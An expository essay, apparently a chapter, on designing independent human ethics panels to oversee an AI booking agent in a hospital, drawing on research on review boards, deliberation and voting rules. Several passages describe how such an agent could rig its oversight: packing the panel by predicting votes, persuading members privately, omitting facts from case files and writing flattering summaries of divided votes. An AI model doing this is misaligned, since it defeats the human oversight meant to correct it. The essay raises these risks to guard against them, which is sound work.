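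A panel's chair may not notice any of this. The same group surveyed the chairs of boards at 107 medical schools and research hospitals. All the chairs who had recently dealt with a conflict said that no conflicted member had ever voted, yet a third of respondents to the earlier survey of members said they had voted despite a conflict at least once. Harvard Gazette's *Policies regarding IRB members' industry contacts often lacking* quotes Campbell's conclusion that many chairs have no idea what these members do. The surveys covered different periods, so the answers don't strictly contradict each other. Still, a panel would be wise to record which conflicted members left the room instead of relying on the chair's memory.

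These surveys measure ties and behaviour, but can't show whether a tie changed a verdict. Imaging Technology News reported that finding out would take a different method, such as reviewing cases that had gone wrong to see whether a relationship contributed.

Friendships between board members and researchers are harder to count. Klitzman (2011) studied such ties in *Members of the Same Club*, using his interviews with 46 people from American boards. One co-chair compared a meeting to a locker room because the men on the board were so friendly with the researcher who had come to explain his study. She wondered whether a board from elsewhere, with no personal relationships, would have been stricter. Members might also want to hold back a rival or help the institution that employs them.

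An institution can have its own conflict of interest. At one university, health researchers wanted to use employees' medical records to find out whether lower-paid staff had the same access to care as better-paid staff. The administration blocked the study, citing confidentiality. An interviewee pointed out that the findings might have embarrassed the university. A hospital could give similarly respectable reasons for keeping a panel from learning which patients miss appointments.

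Removing everyone with a conflict of interest can leave a panel without the expertise it needs. One board had a cardiologist who consulted for all the relevant companies and so couldn't review their studies, which left nobody who knew the field. Another board kept a member whose own research group had submitted a study. He explained why an experiment that seemed crazy made sense, and the other members were still tough on it. Klitzman interviewed people but didn't watch the meetings, so we can't tell from his work how often friendship affects a decision. The interviews do suggest letting a conflicted expert answer questions and then leave before the others discuss the case.

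A panel is captured when it drifts towards the interests of those it is meant to judge, which can happen without a bribe. A panel that met the same developer's staff every month for three years could come to resemble Klitzman's club. People find it hard to be stern with a pleasant colleague, so an AI system could have the same effect on its advisors if it answered promptly, remembered what each of them cared about and thanked them for their help. No study has tested this.

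### When the applicant can predict the answer

A drug company may know which review boards are quick, but an AI system may be able to predict what each of its advisors will say.

The jury system of Gordon and colleagues predicted how particular people would rate an online comment. Language models can also predict people's answers to much broader questions. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a model predict each person's answers to a standard social survey. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. For example, if someone repeated 80% of their answers, the model would get about 68% of that person's answers right.

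An agent that chooses a panel's members can decide the vote even if it isn't very good at predicting how each person will vote. Suppose that half of the people willing to sit on the hospital's panel would approve the booking policy, and that a majority of its nine members decides. A random panel would approve it 50% of the time. Now suppose the agent can predict each person's vote with 60% accuracy and fills the panel with people it expects to approve. Each member then has a 60% chance of approving, and the chance of a majority rises to 73%. With 75% accuracy, it rises to 95%. These figures assume that members vote independently. Their votes would not be fully independent after a discussion, but a panel that starts with seven supporters is unlikely to reject the policy.

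The nine seats don't prevent this. With five candidates for each seat, there are 5⁹, or nearly two million, possible panels. Every one would include an ethicist, an outside statistician and three members of the group that bears the burden, and would look balanced. Some patients who have missed appointments would still approve the policy, and the agent could find and appoint them.

An agent could skew its panel without intending a particular verdict. A developer might tell it to choose advisors who reply quickly and give constructive answers. But people who see a serious problem often reply slowly because they have more to explain, and "constructive" can come to mean "willing to help the plan go ahead". An agent trained on completed tasks could also learn that tasks tend to be completed after it consults certain advisors, and favour those advisors as a result. Speed could have a similar effect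 in the market for ethics boards.

If an AI knows how each candidate will vote, it can't choose the panel without influencing the verdict, even if it tries to be fair. It could try to pick a panel that reflects the whole range of opinion, but someone would have to define that range, and the AI would know the likely result of each definition. The simplest remedy is for the AI not to choose the panel.

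An outsider could also use the same predictions to check a panel, by running the predictor on the appointed members and on a thousand random panels from the same pool. If the random panels would approve the policy about half the time and the appointed one nearly always, whoever made the appointments should have to explain why. This would work only if the outsider could see the whole pool, including the people not appointed.

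An agent that doesn't choose the panel could still persuade its members afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it up to 27% more so. Tailoring the argument to the individual had less effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

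Those were short conversations with people on their own. A panel member may be harder to persuade because she has eight colleagues to argue with, one of them a statistician. But a member who spends an evening alone with the agent, asking it to explain the policy, is in much the same position as the people in the experiment. The agent should therefore answer members' questions where the whole panel can read the answers. A member who changes her mind because of a true and relevant fact has been well advised, but her colleagues can only judge whether that happened if they can see what the agent told her.

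### Google's council

An appointment can also fail because people don't accept it, as Google found in 2019. On 26 March that year the company announced an outside council of eight people, all chosen by Google, to advise it on the ethics of AI. They included academics, a former American diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

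More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James, mainly because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, a privacy researcher, said he wouldn't serve. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

Both sides had a case. Google's products affect conservatives too, and a council without any would have struggled to claim that it represented the public as a whole. The employees objected that a seat on the council would lend Google's authority to views they thought harmed people whom its products could also harm. Because Google announced a finished list of members, people argued about one member's character and politics instead of what each seat was for. The dispute also ended the work of the other six members.

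A developer could publish a list of the panel's seats and the criteria for filling them before naming anybody, and allow a few weeks for objections. People would still disagree, but they might do so before a member had accepted the job, and an objection to one candidate wouldn't have to end the panel. Having an outside body appoint the members would also help, because critics of a member would have less reason to see the choice as a statement of the company's values.

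### Safeguards and what they cost

Independent boards that GAO interviewed described internal safeguards such as barring members from owning shares in the company, keeping sales staff out of meetings, and preventing investors from seeing the protocols. These rules are sensible and easy to adopt, though some experts told GAO there was little evidence that they lead to more ethical decisions. The rules also leave the applicant free to choose another board.

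Basel, in Switzerland, stopped applicants from looking for a more lenient ethics board. In 1999 Swiss authorities learned that a company there was recruiting asylum seekers and people from Eastern Europe for drug trials, with consent forms in languages that participants didn't understand. The lead investigator was a director of both the company and the local branch of the commercial board that had approved the trials. Lemmens and Elliott describe how Basel then required boards to get official approval and gave them exclusive jurisdiction. Basel approved no commercial boards, and the Swiss Supreme Court upheld the rules.

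An outside body could do the same for an AI panel by appointing its members and hearing every case from that developer. The hospital might ask a patients' organisation to do it. This would be slower, and the patients' organisation would have its own interests and might know little about statistics. It also wouldn't fully remove the developer's influence, because somebody has to choose the outside body. A public authority with a legal duty to appoint the members would solve that problem, but none exists for AI panels, and such an authority could become too friendly with the companies it dealt with. Sending every case to one panel also makes a bad panel harder to escape, so there needs to be a route of appeal.

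A random draw from a fixed pool is the best protection against someone using predicted votes to choose the panel. The agent may know how all 45 candidates would vote, but it can do little with that knowledge if a public lottery picks the nine members. There must be only one draw, since a developer who could reject the result could keep drawing until it got a panel it liked. Whoever fills the pool still has a good deal of power, because if all 45 candidates are enthusiasts, the whole panel will be too.

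Random selection can also produce a lopsided panel. If opinion in a large pool is evenly divided, about 18% of random panels of nine will have at least seven members on the same side. Drawing separately for each seat guarantees the right mix of experience but not of opinion. A second panel would help guard against a lopsided draw.

Fixed terms protect a member who refuses. If the hospital can remove the statistician after an awkward question, the next one will know that. Renewable terms are only slightly better, because a member who wants another term has a reason to be agreeable as the first ends. A single term of two or three years avoids that and gives friendships less time to form. But the panel then loses people just as they become good at the work, and has to put up with a lazy or disruptive member for longer. The outside body should be able to remove someone for missing meetings or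 hiding a conflict, but never for how they voted.

The hospital could also pay the panel's costs for the whole term in advance to a charity, which would then pay the members and any experts they consulted. Managers couldn't cut the budget after a refusal, but they would have less control over waste and would still decide how much to pay next time. A fund shared by many hospitals would further reduce managers' influence over the panel, because no single hospital could threaten it by leaving.

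The easiest safeguard to set up is probably a public log of every consultation. The developer would enter each case before the panel answered, and the entry would stay even if the panel refused or the developer withdrew. GAO's investigators could leave two boards that objected without creating any public record. Drug companies have a similar advantage because, according to The New York Times, a federal database conceals the names of the boards that review their trials. With a log, a third panel could see that two others had objected and read their reasons.

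A log that recorded how each member voted would be excellent data for training a system to predict their votes, so the public version should give the panel's verdict and reasons without attaching names to votes. A developer may also consult the panel less often if every consultation becomes public, and even an independent panel is useless if nobody consults it. The log would work best if the developer had to consult the panel on certain kinds of decision, so that a missing entry would be a breach.

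For the booking policy, the patients' organisation could keep a pool of five candidates for each of the nine seats, draw one name for each seat in public, and appoint those people for two years. The hospital would pay in advance, and the agent would log the case before anyone read it. The booking clerk and the nurse would still not be independent, because the hospital employs all the candidates for their seats. The hospital could borrow a clerk and a nurse from another hospital, but they would know less about the local patients and routines. If it uses its own staff, the other seven members should know that the clerk's and the nurse's managers want the policy.

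## Putting the question and collecting the answers

The hospital's panel now has nine members, who need to know what the booking agent proposes. The wording of the proposal and the order in which people answer can change the verdict even if nobody's values change. Researchers who collect expert opinion have developed procedures to limit these effects. Nobody has tested the procedures on a panel advising an AI system, but most would be easy to adapt.

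### Writing and checking the case file

The booking agent should write the first draft of the case file because it knows the policy best. The file should set out the exact rule the agent would follow, how many patients the rule would affect, what would happen without it, and which alternatives the agent rejected. It should also list what the agent doesn't know and any earlier refusals.

The wording of the question can be slanted. "Should the hospital keep its most popular slots for the patients most likely to use them?" describes the same policy as "Should the hospital give worse slots to people who missed appointments because they were ill?" The file should include both versions.

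Omissions are harder to notice than loaded words. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that partisan bias in AI summaries of parliamentary debates came mainly from leaving out what speakers had said, and less from misrepresenting it. Someone who read only the finished case file could confirm that every sentence was true without noticing that the most important fact was missing.

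The patients' organisation should therefore appoint a checker who can see the hospital's records. Before opening the file, the checker should list what it ought to contain, such as the reasons patients gave for missing appointments and the results of any past trial of reminders. The checker should then ask the agent about anything on the list that is missing from the file. The checker may be biased too, so members should receive the agent's draft with the checker's additions marked.

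### First answers in private

Each member should get the file separately, about a week before the meeting, and answer the question before talking to the others. The answer should include a verdict, the reasons for it, and a confidence level from 0 to 100. Members who think the policy would cause more absences should also estimate how many more, with a lowest and highest plausible figure.

The main reason to collect answers first is that people change their moral judgements to match a group. Bocian, Gonidis and colleagues (2024), in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, asked 103 people in Poland, mostly women and mostly young, to judge privately whether the person in each of 20 short stories was mainly good or mainly bad. In one story, a woman got a job because her father was friends with the boss. At least two weeks later, participants judged the stories again aloud, after three actors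 had all given the opposite answer. They reversed their private judgement 43% of the time.

Some participants might have changed their minds anyway, since the researchers chose ambiguous cases. A real panel is also rarely unanimous against one member. But in a second experiment, in virtual reality, participants reversed their judgements 28% of the time, and it made no difference whether they believed people or an AI controlled the other characters. The booking agent should therefore not tell members which answer it expects.

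The best-known way to protect private answers is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and the experts answer again, often for three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a forceful or senior person to dominate. *Consensus core outcome rating for the Japanese neonatal pain guidelines* describes a panel that chose Delphi because the babies' parents tended to express strong opinions in face-to-face discussions. On ethics boards, people usually worry instead that lay members will defer to scientists, and anonymity helps with that too.

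Repeating the questions doesn't necessarily improve the answers. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reports experiments in which experts who revised their estimates after seeing the group's answers were no more or less accurate than those who didn't. It still recommends asking experts individually first and holding any discussion afterwards.

Before the meeting, the coordinator should send all nine answers to every member without names. Members can still guess who wrote about confidence intervals and who wrote about pushing a wheelchair to the bus stop. But they will see the arguments before they see who is making them, and a patient who disagrees with the statistician may find that three other people do too.

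### What discussion adds

The best evidence for letting advisors discuss a question after they answer privately, even if discussion makes people conform, comes from questions with known answers. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked a live audience of 5,180 people eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, they answered all eight alone again.

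The average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of 1,400 people's separate first answers. On questions that nobody had discussed, averages of the revised answers improved by less than 3%, so a second chance to think doesn't explain the gain. In a smaller repeat with 100 people, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together, though they also said they had followed whoever sounded most confident.

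Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes newer experiments by Navajas's group, which attributes the gain to breaking a problem into parts. The hospital's panel could break up the question of harm by asking how many patients would get a worse slot, how many of those would miss it, and what would happen to them medically.

Discussion is even more useful when someone can prove the answer. In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière (2021) asked 1,958 visitors to French science fairs to answer one problem each alone, then discuss it with their neighbours. The share of correct answers rose from 12% to 84% on one logic puzzle and from 41% to 91% on another. On two factual questions, individual answers improved, while the group average improved on one and stayed about as accurate on the other. The researchers also asked two ethical questions, such as how much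 compensation to pay someone who lost a little finger at work, but drew no strong conclusion because these had no correct answer.

Experiments on moral questions can show whether discussion changes people's answers, but not whether it improves them. Utilitarian answers favour the best overall outcome, even at someone's expense. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, they made up 52.9% of answers when people relied on intuition, 43.7% when they thought alone and 37.0% when they talked in a group. A utilitarian would say that discussion made the answers worse.

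Discussion can also push a group towards an extreme, an effect called group polarisation. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants talked only with people from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, and opinions within each group became more alike. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), by the same researchers, reports that even people's anonymous statements became more extreme after discussion, so a secret final ballot won't undo the effect.

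Mixed groups with good information seem to do better. *Deliberative Distortions* examined 21 Deliberative Polls, in which members of the public read balanced briefing material and discuss it in small groups. Across 2,601 combinations of group and issue, it found no routine or strong tendency for groups to become more extreme, become more alike, or move towards the views of their socially advantaged members. This is encouraging for a varied panel with a checked case file, although members of the public discussing politics may defer to each other less than a patient on the panel would defer to a statistician.

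On balance, the hospital should have its panel meet, but only after collecting the members' first written answers. The chair could begin with the points on which these answers differ, and ask members with an unusual view to explain it before the specialists speak. The experiments also strengthen the case for a second panel. Navajas and colleagues found that discussion made people within a group more alike but made the groups differ more from one another, so a second panel might well raise a point that the first had dropped during discussion.

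Combining private answers with a meeting is an established method. In the IDEA protocol (short for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), people answer privately, discuss, and answer privately again before someone combines the final answers. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used the protocol to assess emerging issues in biological engineering. Participants used the discussion to share their thinking and agree on what terms meant, but didn't try to reach consensus, and their scores stayed anonymous in both rounds.

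### Finding out why members disagree

Suppose that in the first round four members approve the booking policy, three want changes and two reject it. The chair needs to know whether they disagree about the facts, about what the policy is, or about what is fair, and can test for each with a different follow-up question.

| Source of the split | Example | Follow-up question | Can information close it? |
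|---|---|---|---|
| The proposal | The relative thinks a "worse slot" means a wait of several more weeks, while the clerk thinks it means 8 a.m. | "A patient has missed two appointments and needs a third. What will the agent offer?" | Nearly always |
| The facts | The nurse expects more absences among patients given worse slots, and the clerk doesn't. | "If a three-month trial showed no increase in absences, would you change your verdict?" | Often, if someone can collect the data |
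| Values | The lay member thinks it unfair to treat people according to a prediction, while the patient who nearly always attends thinks it fair. | "If the predictions were accurate and absences didn't rise, would the policy still be wrong?" | Rarely |

The chair should first check that members understand the proposal the same way, because they can't usefully debate it otherwise. Each member should write down what the agent would offer the patient before anyone reads an answer aloud. If the nine answers differ, the agent needs to clarify the file, which may quickly resolve some of the disagreement.

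People may disagree about facts because they have different ideas of what causes what. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* notes that discussion can bring out rival causal explanations that need further investigation. A hospital clerk may believe that most patients who miss appointments forget them, while a nurse believes that most are too ill to come. The hospital could find out by phoning 100 patients who missed appointments, which would be more useful than another hour of discussion.

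An apparent clash of values can also depend on factual beliefs. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, studied a discussion event with more than 500 American voters. According to Colorado Politics (2026), Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many of these Republicans had worried that the immigrants paid no taxes and might commit crimes, but learned that they pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. But the facts didn't settle the question for everyone, since 40% still supported the policy afterward.

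People aren't always good at predicting what would change their minds. A member may say that a successful trial would satisfy her, then raise a new objection when it succeeds. She may have thought of something important, or she may have objected on principle all along. Asking her to write down in advance what result would be enough makes it easier to tell which. Two members can also agree that the risk of extra absences is about one in ten but disagree, because their values differ, about whether to take that risk with sick people.

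When values divide the panel, more data from the agent would mostly waste the members' time, and a different proposal may help more. The lay member and the patient who nearly always attends might both accept trying reminders and transport first, while still disagreeing about fairness. If no policy is acceptable to both sides, the panel needs a voting rule.

### When an AI writes the group's answer

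After the discussion, members fill in the same form again in private and say what, if anything, changed their minds. The hospital may then want one statement from the panel as well as the nine forms. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system built to draft such statements, called the Habermas Machine.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then combined the predicted rankings, as in an election, to pick the best statements. Members ranked these and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to draft revised statements, which the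 members also ranked.

In 75 groups, members compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators were participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional.

The process also increased agreement within groups. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages for and against a position, which rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five can move the gap by 40 points, so the average rise amounts to roughly one net change of side for every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change in another 75 groups, whose members read one another's opinions without a mediator. Opinions also converged when the human mediator's statement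 won, so the benefit may come from mediation more than from AI.

People in the minority made up 29% of a group on average, and the machine's first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36, which was more than the minority's share of the group. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, though opinions on Brexit didn't change.

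*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes two criticisms. Volpe argues that designing a system to produce consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of target, training data and voting method builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Volpe's objection is especially serious for an ethics panel. All nine members could endorse the statement "The hospital should reduce missed appointments while treating every patient fairly", and the agent still wouldn't know what to do. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement instead of hiding it. That is true, but a system scored on endorsement is not specifically rewarded for describing the disagreement clearly.

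The machine also doesn't check facts, so it could turn nine people's shared mistake into a well-written statement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), by members of the same team, adds that the machine may misread people who express themselves less clearly or come from under-represented groups. A patient who writes two sentences could lose influence to an ethicist who writes two pages. The paper suggests showing participants the machine's predictions about them and letting them correct mistakes.

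Newer projects use AI at other points in the process. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and returning to a discussion take so much time. That may suit a consultation of thousands, but it would defeat the purpose of a panel of nine, since the booking agent would be consulting other AIs' guesses about what its advisors think.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) tested using AI before the discussion instead, with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups. Some first talked to a chatbot that helped them examine their own views without steering them. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than those of people who hadn't reflected beforehand, so a typical discussion after the chatbot would beat about 62% of those without any reflection. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations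 higher than those of people who had reflected unaided. The gain was largest in groups that disagreed. The hospital could offer its members something similar, as long as the chatbot isn't the booking agent.

### Who writes the summary

The booking agent shouldn't write the summary of the panel's answers either. Even an AI with no interest in the result can leave people out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising public opinion, including 1,000 opinions about tariffs. A separate model, trained on people's ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary captured each opinion. Opinions from people who thought they were in a minority scored lower, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on a question about AI. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

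These gaps are modest, and newer models may do better. The Habermas Machine gave minorities at least their fair share, perhaps because it worked with small groups and let members criticise the draft. But the booking agent needs approval to finish its task, and none of these systems did. The agent could write that "members broadly supported the policy, subject to safeguards" when five approved and four refused, including the three who would get the worse slots. That wording might be defensible, and a busy manager would probably not read past it.

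The hospital hardly needs a summary, because the panel's nine answers of 200 words each come to 1,800 words, which a manager can read in under ten minutes. If the hospital still wants one, someone from the patients' organisation should write it, and each panel member should check how it describes their view. Another AI system could help with a much larger consultation, but it might share the agent's blind spots if it had similar training.

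The record should give the verdicts from both rounds. If approvals rise from five to eight, members' explanations for changing their minds are the best available evidence of whether they were persuaded or pressured. Members who still disagree should write their own dissent, which neither the agent nor the majority can edit, and the hospital should receive it with the verdict. If the relative warns that carers can't get a patient dressed and across town by 8 a.m., the hospital can check whether patients who rely on carers are the ones who stop coming.

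## Combining divided votes into one opinion

Suppose that in the final round six of the nine members approve the booking policy, while the relative and the two patients who have missed appointments reject it. Whether the panel has approved the policy depends on the aggregation rule, which turns the members' answers into one opinion. Even the simplest rules, which count every member equally, can produce opposite verdicts from the same votes.

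### The same verdicts under three rules

The three English committees that reviewed the same 18 applications never had to reach a joint decision. But Angell and colleagues list all 54 verdicts, so readers can work out what the joint decisions would have been under different rules. A rule could block a study if at least one committee gave an unfavourable verdict, if at least two did, or only if all three did. Only six applications received any unfavourable verdict, so none of these rules would have blocked the other 12.

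| Application | Committee 1 | Committee 2 | Committee 3 | If one refusal blocks | If two are needed | If all three are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unfavourable | Unfavourable | Unfavourable | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| 6 | Provisional | Unfavourable | Unfavourable | Refused | Refused | Not refused |
| 7 | Provisional | Provisional | Unfavourable | Refused | Not refused | Not refused |
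| 9 | Unfavourable | Outside remit | Provisional | Refused | Not refused | Not refused |
| 10 | Provisional | Provisional | Unfavourable | Refused | Not refused | Not refused |
| 13 | Provisional | Provisional | Unfavourable | Refused | Not refused | Not refused |
| Total refused | | | | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Six of the 18 applications fail under the strictest rule, which gives every committee a veto, and one fails under the most lenient. Committee 3 alone refused three of those six (applications 7, 10 and 13), which shows how a veto rule gives the most power to whoever objects most often.

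Application 9 shows that "majority" can be ambiguous. One committee refused it, one asked for changes and one said it wasn't theirs to judge. If the third answer counts as an abstention, the vote is tied at one each, and the rule needs to cover ties.

The table applies each rule to votes already cast, but the committees might have voted differently if they had known the rule. A committee that could block a study alone might hesitate to refuse it, while one that expected to be outvoted might refuse more freely.

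### When a majority is likely to be right

The best-known argument for majority voting is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when there are two options, one of them correct. Each voter must have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and one voter's mistakes must not make another's more likely. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote, and a big enough group is almost certain to.

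Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, give the formula. Suppose that each of the nine panel members is right 70% of the time. There are 126 ways to choose five people out of nine, so the chance that exactly five are right is

126 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.172

If nine advisors answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. This is the sum of the chances that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine of them are right, which are 0.172, 0.267, 0.267, 0.156 and 0.040. The majority of a panel of three such advisors would be right about 78% of the time, and of a panel of 25, about 98%.

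The theorem also implies that when each member is wrong more often than right, adding members makes the majority less accurate. If each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right just 27% of the time. Members could be wrong this often if the agent's case file misled most readers.

The 90% is an average over all possible votes, and a close vote deserves much less confidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for how much confidence a particular vote deserves. Once the members' accuracy is fixed, the result depends only on the winning margin.

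If each member is right 70% of the time, a 9–0 vote is almost certainly right, a 6–3 vote is right 93% of the time, and a 5–4 vote is right only 70% of the time. A 5–4 vote is no more reliable than one member's opinion, because the other eight votes cancel out. The hospital should therefore see the vote count as well as the verdict.

### Nine members with the same blind spot

Real advisors rarely make independent mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops voters from copying one another but doesn't make their errors independent. The voters may still have seen the same evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same hot, noisy room.

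Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of related sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. *Odds Law* (2026) derives a simple version for voting. If n members vote and the correlation between any two of them is r, the panel counts for

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent members. A correlation of 0 means that one member's errors reveal nothing about another's, and 1 means that they always err together. For nine members with a correlation of 0.5, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8. Adding members hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/r, which here is two.

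The formula measures how much the share of votes varies from case to case. It doesn't give the panel's accuracy directly, because accuracy depends on how the members come to share errors. Suppose that in half of all cases the members judge independently, and in the other half they are all swayed by the same argument and vote the same way. Any two members then have a correlation of 0.5. The majority is right 90% of the time in the first half and 70% in the second, or 80% overall. A panel of thousands would still be right only 70% of the time in the second half, so it couldn't do better than 85% overall.

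Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for an ethics panel, so 0.5 is only an illustration, but the effect is clear in panels of language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

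Human annotators did better, equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the three sets of items that Kohli tested. This is some reason to prefer people to a panel of AI models, but the comparison favours people because the "right" answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The questions were also about language, not ethics.

The nine members of the hospital's panel could all make the same errors, because they read the same case file and the agent wrote most of it. A tenth member who read that file would add little. Phoning some of the patients who missed appointments would add more, because their answers don't depend on what the agent wrote. A second panel also gives less reassurance if it works from the first panel's file.

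Discussion can make the members' errors more alike too, which is another reason to keep their private first answers.

### Voting without a right answer

Condorcet's theorem assumes that one of the two options is correct. This is reasonable when the question is whether worse slots would cause more absences, but much more doubtful when the question is whether reliable patients deserve better slots.

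But the theorem doesn't require moral truths that are independent of what people think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a standard society has already agreed on would be enough, as long as it exists before the vote. For example, if the hospital has promised that nobody will wait longer because of illness, the panel can be right or wrong about whether the policy keeps that promise. Without such a standard, a 9–0 vote shows that nine people agree but doesn't make their view more likely to be true.

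Voting still has advantages. It ends the argument, and majority rule overrules as few members as possible. Voting also gives people a say in decisions that affect them, which Baum calls the procedural justification. Baum contrasts this with the claim that crowds reach better results, which needs a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd.

The procedural argument applies to only some of the hospital's nine members, because the patients and the relative would live under the policy but the outside statistician wouldn't. So when the members disagree about values, a 6–3 vote shows that the hospital consulted nine people fairly and that three still object. It can't show that the policy is right or that the public accepts it.

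### When the reasons win and the proposal loses

A panel can also contradict itself without any member doing so. Suppose everyone agrees that the booking policy is acceptable only if the harm to patients is small and patients were properly told about it. Three of the members answer as follows:

| Member | Is the harm small? | Were patients properly told? | Approve the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic nurse | Yes | No | No |
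| Relative | No | Yes | No |
| Booking clerk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but a majority says the harm is small, a majority says patients were properly told, and a majority still rejects the policy that meets both conditions. This happens because only the clerk belongs to both of the first two majorities.

A group's majority votes on separate questions can conflict with its vote on the conclusion that depends on them. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. The problem first came up in law, where three judges may have to decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it. List and Pettit give a more extreme example, in which three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Most think the danger is serious, most think the device would work and most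 think they could bear the loss, yet all three vote against buying it.

They proved that changing the size of the majority can't fully solve the problem. No rule can accept every combination of consistent opinions, treat all members alike, treat all questions alike, and always give a complete and consistent set of answers, so a panel has to give up at least one of these. It could let the chair settle contradictions, but then the members would no longer be equal. It could require more than two thirds of the votes on each of the three questions in the table, which prevents contradictions but may leave questions unanswered. Or it could give priority to some questions and work out the rest from those.

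The usual choice is between voting on the conditions, which approves the policy in the example, and voting on the conclusion, which rejects it. List shows in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* that such conflicts needn't be rare. If each member independently has a 60% chance of accepting each of two conditions, only about 36% will accept both, so a large panel would almost certainly accept each condition and reject the proposal. Real opinions are less random, and nobody has counted how often this happens on ethics boards.

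Voting on the conditions works better when people can judge each condition fairly well but often get one of them wrong. Suppose all nine members vote and each is right about each condition 65% of the time. Each member then has only a 42% chance (0.65 × 0.65) of recognising that a good policy meets both conditions. The figures below use the same formula as before and assume independent errors.

| What the panel votes on | Chance of approving a policy that meets both conditions | Chance of approving a policy that fails one |
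|---|---|---|
| The conditions | 69% | 14% |
| The conclusion | 32% | 3% |

Voting on the conclusion blocks more bad policies, but at the cost of blocking most good ones.

In other cases, voting on the conditions is dangerous. List imagines experts deciding whether a space shuttle is safe. Most of them correctly believe that something is wrong, but they suspect different parts. If they vote on each part separately, the majority clears every part and the shuttle flies. The booking panel could make the same mistake. Two members might worry about patients with cancer, two about carers and two about shift workers. The panel would dismiss each worry by seven votes to two, even though six of the nine members expect the policy to hurt somebody.

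Members can also manipulate a vote on the conditions more easily than a vote on the conclusion. The nurse thinks the harm is small but wants the policy to fail, so she could say that the harm is large and change the result. When the panel votes only on the conclusion, she gains nothing by voting dishonestly. List shows that if everybody voted on the conditions with only the outcome in mind, the two methods would give the same verdict. The members' private first answers offer some protection, because a nurse who wrote "small" a week earlier would have to explain the change.

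The hospital would probably do best to let the vote on the conclusion decide and to record the votes on the conditions as well. The agent would learn very little from the refusal alone. The full table shows that the nurse's only objection is that patients weren't properly told, which the hospital can fix with a clearer letter. If the letter satisfied her, the policy would pass by two votes to one, with the relative still objecting that the harm is too great. Someone other than the agent should write the list of conditions, because the agent could make the policy easier to approve by leaving one out.

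### Five ways to count nine votes

All nine members voted on the policy at the start, and six approved it. The table shows the result of that vote under five rules.

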